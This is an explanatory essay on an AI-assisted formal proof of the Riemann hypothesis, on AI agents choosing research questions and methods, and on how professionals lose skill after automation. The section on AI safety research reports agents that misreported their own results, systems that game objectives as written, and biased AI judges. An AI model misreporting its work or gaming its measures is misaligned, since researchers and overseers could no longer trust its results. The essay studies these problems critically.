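Many reports, including Mint's and The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, describe the proof as 250,000 pages long. The number comes from a footnote in Alpöge's note. He explained that he had released only the Lean code because it would be inappropriate to post "some massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'", but that he had amused himself by trying anyway and had reached more than 250,000 pages. He later apologised for the joke, according to International Business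 Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He published no document of that length. The code would fill roughly that many pages if printed at 70 lines a page, so the figure is little help in estimating the length of a written proof.

Another project gives a better idea of the length in ordinary pages. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, about 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or some 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, Alpöge's 17.4 million lines would correspond to about 8,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The rate must vary a good deal between subjects and AI systems, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller.

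Much of the code may also repeat known mathematics. The library's only direct dependency is Mathlib, so it must include proofs of any established theorems it needs that Mathlib lacks. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s, was about 14 million lines long.

Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify his proof greatly, probably right away. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has released a draft explaining the proof's methods. By 25 November other researchers had begun work on shorter versions, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*.

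### A rival draft and an undecided prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University made public a different attempt at the same problem. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. He said his 940-page manuscript was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the argument credible and free of major gaps. Vakil soon reported that readers using AI had found possible problems in it.

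Nobody yet knows whether Masullo's proof works, but a reader who doubts something on page 600 of his draft can ask him about it, and he can explain what he meant and perhaps fix it. Alpöge's proof does work, but a reader may find no one to ask why it takes a particular step.

Conrad said it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Conrad was hardly neutral, since he was the adviser of the man whose work the proof overshadowed, but many mathematicians would expect an author to be able to defend a paper. The objection is weaker because Alpöge had the argument formalised before releasing it, rather than leaving referees to look for mistakes, and said what he had not mastered. If he had kept the proof private until he understood it fully, nobody else could have started to study it.

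The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do. The two-year wait normally gives people time to find mistakes, but since this proof has already been verified, the time may be more useful for finding an explanation.

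### Compared with the four-colour proof

| | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who devised the strategy | Kempe and Heesch, then Appel and Haken | Alpöge chose the direction; by his account, Claude supplied many of the later ideas |
| Who could explain it on release | Appel, Haken and Koch, apart from the individual cases | Nobody in full |
| What a reader had to trust | Long checks by hand and purpose-built programs | A short statement and its definitions, Lean's logic, several general-purpose checkers and the hardware |

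In 1976 mathematicians could follow the strategy but worried about the calculations. In 2026 they have much less reason to worry about correctness, but they don't yet understand the strategy because readers haven't extracted some of the main ideas from the code.

This lack of understanding may be temporary. Unlike AlphaFold's network, a Lean proof is opaque only because it has too many steps, and a person could in principle examine each one. Claude is a neural network too, but a mathematician can study the finished proof without knowing how Claude arrived at it. Theta lifts are also an established part of number theory. After decades of work, the proof of the four-colour theorem still depends on checking 633 separate configurations, and there may be no short explanation of why every check succeeds. Nobody has shown that the Riemann proof is like that.

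An earlier result offers some encouragement. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that the proof used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. Alpöge's proof looked very different to Keating at first glance, so it may take longer to understand.

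The work Alpöge gave Claude was large, but it was mostly a task in the strict sense. Riemann had set the goal in 1859, and other people had written the formal statement before the search began. Claude must have made thousands of choices that nobody reviewed one by one. But a poor choice could only waste time or make the proof longer, because the checkers would reject any invalid step.

### OpenAI's 700 manuscripts

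The quasi-Riemann announcement came on the day that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, and Mehta reports 719 manuscripts. The manuscripts dealt with nearly 400 families of problems, including many that had been open for years, and mathematicians began calling the release "The Drop".

Hundreds of separate claims make it harder to ensure that each formal statement means what people think it means, which a proof checker cannot settle. Mehta warns that even the computer checks meant to confirm such results can go wrong. OpenAI had already run into a version of this difficulty in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Clay prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean confirmed the logic,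 but mathematicians still argued about whether the theorem answered the original question.

Mathematicians can nevertheless build on a formal proof quickly. *Linear forms in logarithms of rational numbers* (November 2026) reuses, unchanged, the 1,604 Lean files that accompanied an earlier paper and adds 300 new ones. Some of the reused files apparently came from OpenAI, judging by the name of their licence. Formalising the new argument also showed that one step works the same way however many coordinates the problem has.

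The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, describe reactions to the release that ranged from enthusiasm through apathy to revulsion. They find sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections in many of the manuscripts, so they reject the complaint that the manuscripts explain nothing. But a well-written paper is now weaker evidence than it used to be that its author understands the subject. In September one of the two was asked for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author, and began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. The paper disclosed the use of AI, but too vaguely for him to tell whether the author had thought through the argument or only checked it.

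A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics went further and protested against presenting work of this kind as progress in the discipline. ENTER.CO reports that other researchers dismissed the protest as a profession defending its own interests. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the Riemann proof to inventing a helicopter that can reach the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology and "nothing to do with mountaineering". Her comparison fits people who value mathematics for the process of finding proofs. It fits less well for a number theorist who has spent years on a theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis, and who can use a proof however it was found. Hannah Fry, another mathematician, had a more practical worry about how anyone would justify paying for a university department if AI can advance the subject faster and more cheaply.

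Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks the rise of AI has left many mathematicians in a kind of mourning. He told Superinteressante that the calculator must have upset people who did sums in their heads, but that it was good for humanity. This is a simple argument from precedent, and it suits Lean better than it suits Claude. Lean is a proof checker, so like a calculator it carries out a defined procedure on whatever a person gives it, whereas Claude helped choose the approach to the proof. De Moura can fairly reply that, with the right software, the proof is at least as easy to check as a long division.

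De Moura also told a story about Buzzard, who had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's last theorem. In April 2026 Buzzard laughed when someone asked if AI would help. Months later AI did the work in 11 days. De Moura concluded that one shouldn't bet against AI. An enthusiast for human mathematics could also conclude that handing over the slow, exacting labour of formalising known proofs leaves people more time for everything else.

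Other supporters made the same point more broadly. A writer in *The Post*, quoted in The Week, argued that producing proofs "was never the whole job" and that AI has made mathematical expertise more valuable. Nestor Guillen, a mathematics professor, said that people would no more stop solving problems than stop dancing or writing poetry. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

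### What a certified result leaves undone

The dissatisfaction is older than AI. Hadari and Koberda trace part of it to *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), in which the American mathematician William Thurston challenged the view that mathematics is a succession of definitions, theorems and proofs. Thurston thought progress should be measured by how much better people understand mathematics. On that view, the polite applause for Appel and Haken in Toronto makes sense even if everyone in the hall believed their proof.

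To say more exactly what is missing, Hadari and Koberda start from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as five things that a community shares:

(*L*, *S*, *R*, *Q*, *M*)

Kitcher described a mathematical practice as having five parts: its language and concepts (*L*), accepted statements (*S*), accepted ways of reasoning (*R*), important questions (*Q*), and standards and aims (*M*). He held that mathematics progresses when the whole set changes for good reasons, and not only when *S* gets longer. On 21 November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was added to *S*, along with everything people had proved by assuming it, but the other four parts had hardly had time to change.

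Hadari and Koberda then distinguish four parts of mathematical work. Knowledge is the stock of available results, with the arguments and evidence for them. Understanding is a grasp of how the ideas fit together, clear enough that people can question them. Making sense is slower and happens on a larger scale, because a community may have to change its existing ideas to accommodate the new ones. After Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered a consistent geometry that broke one of Euclid's rules, mathematicians had to rethink what geometry was about. Figuring out means finding concepts and questions that make it possible to investigate a confused subject. Their example is a 17-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which proposed links between distant fields that mathematicians have worked on ever since.

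Certification gave mathematicians knowledge. They could say publicly why they accepted the theorem, unlike a layperson who simply trusts an expert. Hardwig wanted a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, and Sutherland and his colleagues have excellent evidence that the hypothesis is true. But in November they couldn't say why the argument works, which of its ideas matter, or where else those ideas might lead. For example, Alpöge expects the method to also prove the extended Riemann hypothesis. The checks on the existing proof don't help anyone judge whether he is right, whereas a number theorist who understood the proof might quickly see what would go wrong or what would carry over.

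That practical reason to want understanding could weaken. If Claude or a later system can attempt the extended hypothesis and submit the result to Lean, mathematicians may get the next theorem without having understood the last one. Hadari and Koberda accept that mathematics might one day advance without human participation, and that even understanding may not remain exclusively human. They therefore defend human mathematics by arguing that each generation has a responsibility to keep the tradition alive and to leave the next one able to take part in it, whether or not producing theorems still depends on people.

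## AI agents in research: handing over the choice of questions and methods

When Alpöge and Claude set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the question was more than 160 years old and a proof checker could reject any wrong step. Most scientists start with much less. A chemist choosing her next project has no formal statement to prove, and no program can check afterwards whether she chose a good problem. AI companies now offer agents for this kind of work. These systems pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as search engines, programming environments or laboratory robots.

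In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scientist's role can now shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Earlier discovery programs followed rules that scientists had written. He says that people who work with agents no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge or the creative ideas, which he calls a new situation in the history of research. Scientists can run a project this way, but the evidence on how often they do, and on how well the agents choose questions and methods, is only months old.

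### A chemistry project, choice by choice

Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one spent 31 days developing and testing a new way to make organic compounds, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. They combined Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, with Maria, a platform that controls Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. The scientists asked the system to choose a promising direction for research rather than giving it an experiment to perform.

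The system chose to form bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Drug developers want the resulting compounds, but making them often takes several separate operations. The AI proposed doing everything in one vessel. In half an hour it planned 384 experiments, which the robots carried out. The number was probably not the AI's idea, since laboratories commonly use plates with 384 wells. Most reactions did not give the desired result. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped the AI correct the conditions. The project ended with 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

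| Stage | The choice | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Which models and laboratory to use | People |
| Direction | Which kind of reaction to develop | AI |
| Method | Combining the operations in one vessel | AI |
| First round | Which experiments to run | AI |
| Diagnosis | What had gone wrong | Chemists |
| Correction | How to change the conditions | Chemists and AI |

The scientists had no rule for choosing which reaction deserved a month of laboratory time, so they delegated a decision when they let the system pick the direction. They could still check the result by seeing whether a compound formed. But they can't tell from the 52 compounds whether another direction would have produced something more useful. Nobody has yet tested the method on an industrial scale, and the account describes a success for two companies with products to promote.

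In a different arrangement described in the same article, Canadian historian Mark Humphries asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an album of landscapes in 1808. In 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, helped by a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution. Humphries requested the archival documents himself and found a diary entry in which the man described drawing Fort St. Joseph, a scene in the album. The AI chose every step of the search, but this was still a delegated task because Humphries had posed the question and knew what kind of evidence would settle it.

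Machines chose experiments well before language models could. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues introduced in 2004 to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

A simplified example shows how a machine can choose which test to run first. Suppose that exactly one of three genes controls a reaction, and that the probabilities are 50 per cent for gene A and 25 per cent each for B and C. Testing A first identifies the gene half the time. Otherwise, one more test distinguishes B from C, so the average is 1.5 tests. Testing C first identifies the gene only a quarter of the time, and the average is 1.75 tests, so the machine should start with A.

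Nobody chose Adam's experiments one by one, but people had decided in advance what made an experiment worth doing. A critic could inspect the stored hypotheses and dispute them. A language model has no comparable rule for judging which area of chemistry is promising. King expects AI to make Nobel-quality discoveries, but he still lists identifying "questions that are important rather than merely tractable" among the things people do better.

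### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Many more scientists use chatbots than have robotic laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI began giving academic researchers free access to its advanced models. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million research messages from 1,819 scientists in this programme, in fields from biology to physics. OpenAI also surveyed 251 of these scientists. An automatic tool sorted the messages by activity, and the study's researchers saw only its labels, according to 智东西's summary, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

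Reading and learning accounted for 28 per cent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication for 27 per cent. But 68 per cent of the scientists had also sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas. Those messages divided as follows:

| What the scientist wanted | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
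| Improvements to an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| A research question to investigate | 23% |
| Unclear | 6% |

So the scientist supplied the question or the idea in about 71 per cent of these messages. This varied with the stage of the work. According to Liao and colleagues, scientists exploring directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually brought their own and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

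Messages about ideas also made up only 7 per cent of scientists' requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026, according to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026). If 23 per cent of those messages asked for a research question, that is about one request in sixty (0.07 × 0.23). This figure is rough because the 23 per cent also includes messages to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Even a rare request for research questions can matter a great deal, because one question may occupy a laboratory for years. A scientist who asks a model for ten questions and picks one has made the choice herself, but only from the options the model offered, like an astronomer who reads the first fifty entries of a ranked list. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) favour developing AI scientists, and some of them have built one, but in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* they worry about researchers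 "outsourcing judgment without noticing it is being outsourced". This could easily happen when a researcher chooses from a list of suggested questions.

OpenAI also counted how often scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or change its output. They did so after about a third of requests on average, and most often for writing, at 38 per cent. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests that they concentrated on the harder cases. But the count includes only what happened in the conversation, so a scientist who carefully tests a piece of code and finds nothing wrong is counted the same as one who uses it without testing. Many evidently did check, because 45 per cent of survey respondents named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other.

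OpenAI was studying its own users, and all three authors work for the company or receive payment from it. The scientists had applied for free access, which OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits to selected institutions, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. The study had not been peer reviewed. Nobody read the messages, so nobody could check directly whether the tool had sorted them correctly.

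Survey respondents estimated that writing research software without AI would take 2.83 times as long, and 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These are the survey's most striking figures but also its weakest. Alex Glynn, of the University of Louisville, told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Liao himself said it was still unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in published papers, so the study can show how often scientists asked AI for a research question but not how often the answer determined what they did next.

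More than a quarter of the scientists had also used AI to assess manuscripts. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, found this worrying because many journals restrict or forbid the use of AI in peer review. A reviewer who asks a model whether a paper deserves publication and forwards the answer has delegated a decision, rather than a task such as correcting the grammar of her report, and the paper's author may never find out.

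### Execution and judgement

An agent can fail at research by doing the work badly or by misjudging what the work shows. Misjudgement is harder to notice than a failure such as a program crash, because an experiment that stops too soon still produces a number and a tidy write-up.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who report that current agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence. It also cites studies in which agents often failed to finish experiments or reported results that did not match their own code.

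In a separate study, Kanke tried to measure judgement on its own by testing what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running before anyone knows the results. In October 2026 Kanke gave six AI models seven recent papers about language processing and their code, but no suggestions about what to study next. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments. It had to name a numerical result that would count as success for each one, estimate the chance of getting it, and rank the five from most to least worth pursuing. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank.

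Attempting every experiment the agents proposed is a sensible precaution, much as CMS stores a sample of the events that its strictest rules would reject. If only the agents' favourites had been run, nobody could have known whether the others were worse. The method still gives no information about experiments that no agent thought of.

Three other instances of AI models judged the results. Together with the models that checked for earlier work, they rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. The agents were less good at predicting which experiments would earn that rating. Their first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that it was a better guide than the first experiment the agent wrote down. The agents' forecasts were better than assuming the same chance of success for every experiment. They were not measurably better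 than those of a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen the paper and the proposals but had not looked at the code or searched the literature.

A choice that looks like a detail, such as the threshold for success, can determine whether an experiment is recorded as a failure. In one group of experiments, four agents tested whether a language model's own mistakes harm a certain process more than random mistakes of the same size. Three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their experiments succeeded. The fourth had set it at 8 points, so its experiment failed. The reviewers thought all four results supported the idea, but someone who read only the list of successes and failures would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the fourth.

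The study has obvious weaknesses as a test of taste. Two of the three judges were models that had also proposed experiments, although they did not know which model had proposed each one. Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, which rules out most scientific work. The agents knew that every experiment would be attempted, however they ranked it. Kanke compared the agents only with chance and with copies of themselves, so we don't know whether human researchers would have ranked the experiments better.

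People find it hard to judge research ideas in advance too. Kanke describes work by Si and colleagues in which expert researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

Good judgment about which experiments to run matters most when experiments are expensive. If a laboratory can afford to run all five experiments that an AI agent has ranked, the ranking hardly matters. A hospital that can afford only one of five possible clinical trials needs to choose well, and no one will later run the other four to check its choice.

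### Supervised agents at AI companies

AI companies probably delegate more research to AI than any other organisations do. According to Kanke, leading AI companies say that agents now write much of their code and help with more and more of their experiments. When an agent writes the code for an experiment that a person designed, the person has delegated the coding but not the design. The number of experiments that agents help with does not show who chose the experiments or who interpreted the results.

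An agent that runs a project under human supervision does not have full control of it, because the supervisor can stop the work, reject its result or change its direction. How much control the supervisor exercises depends on how often she looks closely enough to do so. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a model faster. The agent considers twenty approaches, drops fifteen and reports on the best of the remaining five. A company could accurately call the project supervised whether the researcher reads about all twenty approaches or only the final report. In the first case the agent has advised her, but in the second it has decided which fifteen to abandon, and she has reviewed a different and much easier decision.

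Companies also seem to have kept the largest choices for people. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR examined agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Agents can still influence an agenda, because managers decide what to fund next based partly on which results they see.

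### Research on the safety of AI

This kind of delegation is harder to check in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A chemist can let an AI plan her experiments and then test the compounds with instruments that don't rely on AI. When an AI system helps to decide whether another AI system is safe, the two may have learned from similar data and miss the same problems. De Prony's two workshops had this weakness when they worked from the same wrong formula.

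Research also involves choices that experiments cannot settle. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce how often a chatbot deceives its users. Someone has to define deception. A measure that counts only false statements would give a perfect score to a chatbot that misleads people with carefully selected truths. If people write the measure and check that it captures what they care about, they can give the agent a defined task and compare its methods fairly. An agent that also writes the measure is deciding what safety means for that chatbot.

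Even a measure that people have written can fail, because AI systems sometimes pursue a score in ways their users did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from many areas of AI research of systems that met an objective as written but missed its purpose. Galileo's telescope misled him about Saturn's ring, but it had no objective to pursue and would have misled him whatever he hoped to find. An agent trying to raise a score may find a weakness in the scoring that nobody noticed, so its errors are more likely to fall where the check is weak.

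King argues that science suits AI particularly well because "nature is honest". Yeast does not try to fool experimenters, unlike a rival in business or war. The argument holds for yeast, and it explains why the chemists at Molecule.one could trust their failed reactions. It helps less when the subject is an AI system that may itself have learned to do well on tests. Even when the data are reliable, an agent can mislead a scientist by reporting them selectively.

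Using AI models as judges does not remove the difficulty. Kanke cites a finding that language models asked to assess research proposals are strongly biased towards approving them. An alignment researcher who relies on such a judge needs to know how it performs on cases where people have already established the answer, just as Hacking's biologists tested a microscope on a grid whose pattern they knew. People can build many such cases for today's chatbots, but building them would be much harder for a system whose work people could no longer follow.

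### A narrower range of questions

A scientist who chooses a bad question wastes their own time. If thousands of scientists consult the same few models, their choices may also become more alike, and no individual scientist would notice. Bik raises this concern, as do Jimenez and colleagues, who add that the danger grows if funders also use AI to assess proposals, because the models may favor proposals that resemble earlier work.

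Kanke's agents often converged. Forty-four per cent of their experiments matched an obvious follow-up, meaning one that a model had listed after reading only the original paper. About two-thirds built on the paper, and only 5 per cent opened a new direction. One paper's appendix gave an argument that its method was correct. The four larger models each tackled that paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same check of the argument, which may have been well worth doing but only needed to be done once.

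However, the tendency to suggest obvious experiments varied between models, and newer ones may show less of it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper and that reviewers found non-obvious. These experiments were at least as likely as the others to be sound, valuable and new.

In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to assess ideas that language models had developed from their papers. The 6,749 who took part rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true the ideas were, and whether they would want to pursue them. Models that answer immediately produced similar ideas, while "reasoning" models, which work through a problem first, produced a wider range. None of the models suggested unprompted that an effect might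 not exist, a possibility that human scientists raise more readily. A field that seldom tests for the absence of an effect will be slow to discover that some of the effects it accepts do not exist.

The scientists' own preferences could narrow research too. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they valued an idea's chance of being true above its novelty. Evans also trained a fairly small model to predict the scientists' ratings. It did so better than leading AI systems and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This is some evidence that AI can learn scientific judgement, at least in the sense that it can predict what scientists will approve of. Such a model will presumably also learn their preference for familiar ideas.

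Evans then looked for similar patterns in 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, claims that something has no effect became much rarer and the range of ideas narrowed. The timing fits the survey results, but it can't establish that ChatGPT was the cause. Other things changed in those years, including the end of the rush to publish on the pandemic and the start of a rush to publish on AI. Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't would help only partly, because early adopters may also be more ambitious, better funded or more inclined to follow fashion.

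AI could also widen the range of theories that scientists explore. Jimenez and colleagues point out that human intuition leads scientists to only a small part of the possible theories in a field. Some of them built Denario, a system of cooperating agents that search the literature, write code and test hypotheses. In one demonstration, the researchers asked Denario to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity consistent, and it found them unaided. Because people had chosen the problem, this is better evidence that agents can search widely for an answer than that they can find a neglected question.

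Having more ideas also means having more to choose between. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and its academic partners, surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need for ways to verify the output. Like OpenAI's figures, these come from a company that sells the tools, though it has little reason to invent a backlog. Somebody has to decide which hypotheses get laboratory time, and if scientists can't read them all, they will be tempted to ask an AI to rank them.

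## Colonoscopy, flying and programming: what happens to skill after delegation

A scientist who lets an AI agent plan her experiments still has to notice when a plan is bad. She probably learned to do that by planning experiments herself, so the more she delegates, the worse she may become at supervising the agent. Engineers saw this problem in factories and cockpits decades before AI agents existed. Most measurements of it come from medicine and programming, and very few come from research science.

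### The operator kept for emergencies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described industrial processes in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not, and automation makes both jobs harder.

An experienced operator needs only a few well-timed adjustments to move a process smoothly to a new level, such as a higher temperature. A beginner overshoots and then corrects too far, so the temperature swings around the target. This kind of skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching automatic controls may be a beginner again. He also takes over at a difficult moment, since something has usually gone wrong and he needs to do something unusual.

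An operator's knowledge fades too. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. Operators in manual control also keep track of what the plant is doing. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up this picture, but an operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without it.

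Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When a computer makes complex decisions faster than a person can, the operator cannot check each one in time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether to follow the operator or the computer when they disagree. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", and a scientist supervising a capable AI agent may face the same one.

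She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator, though unforeseen faults can't be simulated. The most successful automatic systems rarely need a person, so they may need the most investment in training. At one plant, the operators kept in practice by switching the process to manual at night when no managers were present.

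Bainbridge's argument contains three worries. A trained person may forget a skill through lack of use. A novice may never learn it, because the machine does the work that novices used to learn from. A profession may also stop teaching it, until nobody has it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. She reasoned from research on memory and attention, and did not measure how much skill operators lost or how quickly.

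### Pilots and autopilots

An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so a pilot has to be able to take over from the autopilot. In one study that Bainbridge reviewed, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. But they reported planning more when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand.

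That study examined pilots while the autopilot was on, so it does not show what they could still do after years of relying on one. Fortune (2025) mentions evidence that aviation professionals have relied too much on automation at the expense of safety. That differs from losing skill, since a pilot can trust an autopilot too much and still remember how to fly.

### Nineteen Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a trained person's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

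Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. They compared roughly three months before the system arrived with three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that point, when the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

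Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him.

It is harder to show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients examined without AI were slightly younger in the second period, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed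 the result. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37 per cent of these patients.

The fall also varied a great deal between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After, on days without AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
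| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial scores fell the most. Their doctors may have had more skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean could explain the large falls. A centre that scores unusually well in one period, partly by luck, tends to score closer to average in the next, whether or not anything has changed.

Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, which was below their unaided rate in the first period, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have been lower than in the first period. The study cannot distinguish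 between these explanations.

Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and they were still practising it on the days without AI. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused. Someone used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less actively when the marks are missing. Such a lapse could harm patients, but it might be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

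### A different result in Norway

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians' skills had declined after they used AI, and found only the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) that they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

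| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher afterwards than at the start, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found no lasting learning or loss.

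The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7 per cent lower after AI than before, with a margin of error from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish study had estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Although the two studies measured different things, the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size look unlikely, without ruling out a smaller one.

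Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after AI is removed. A less reassuring possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the system enough to lose any skill. It did not improve their results, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect.

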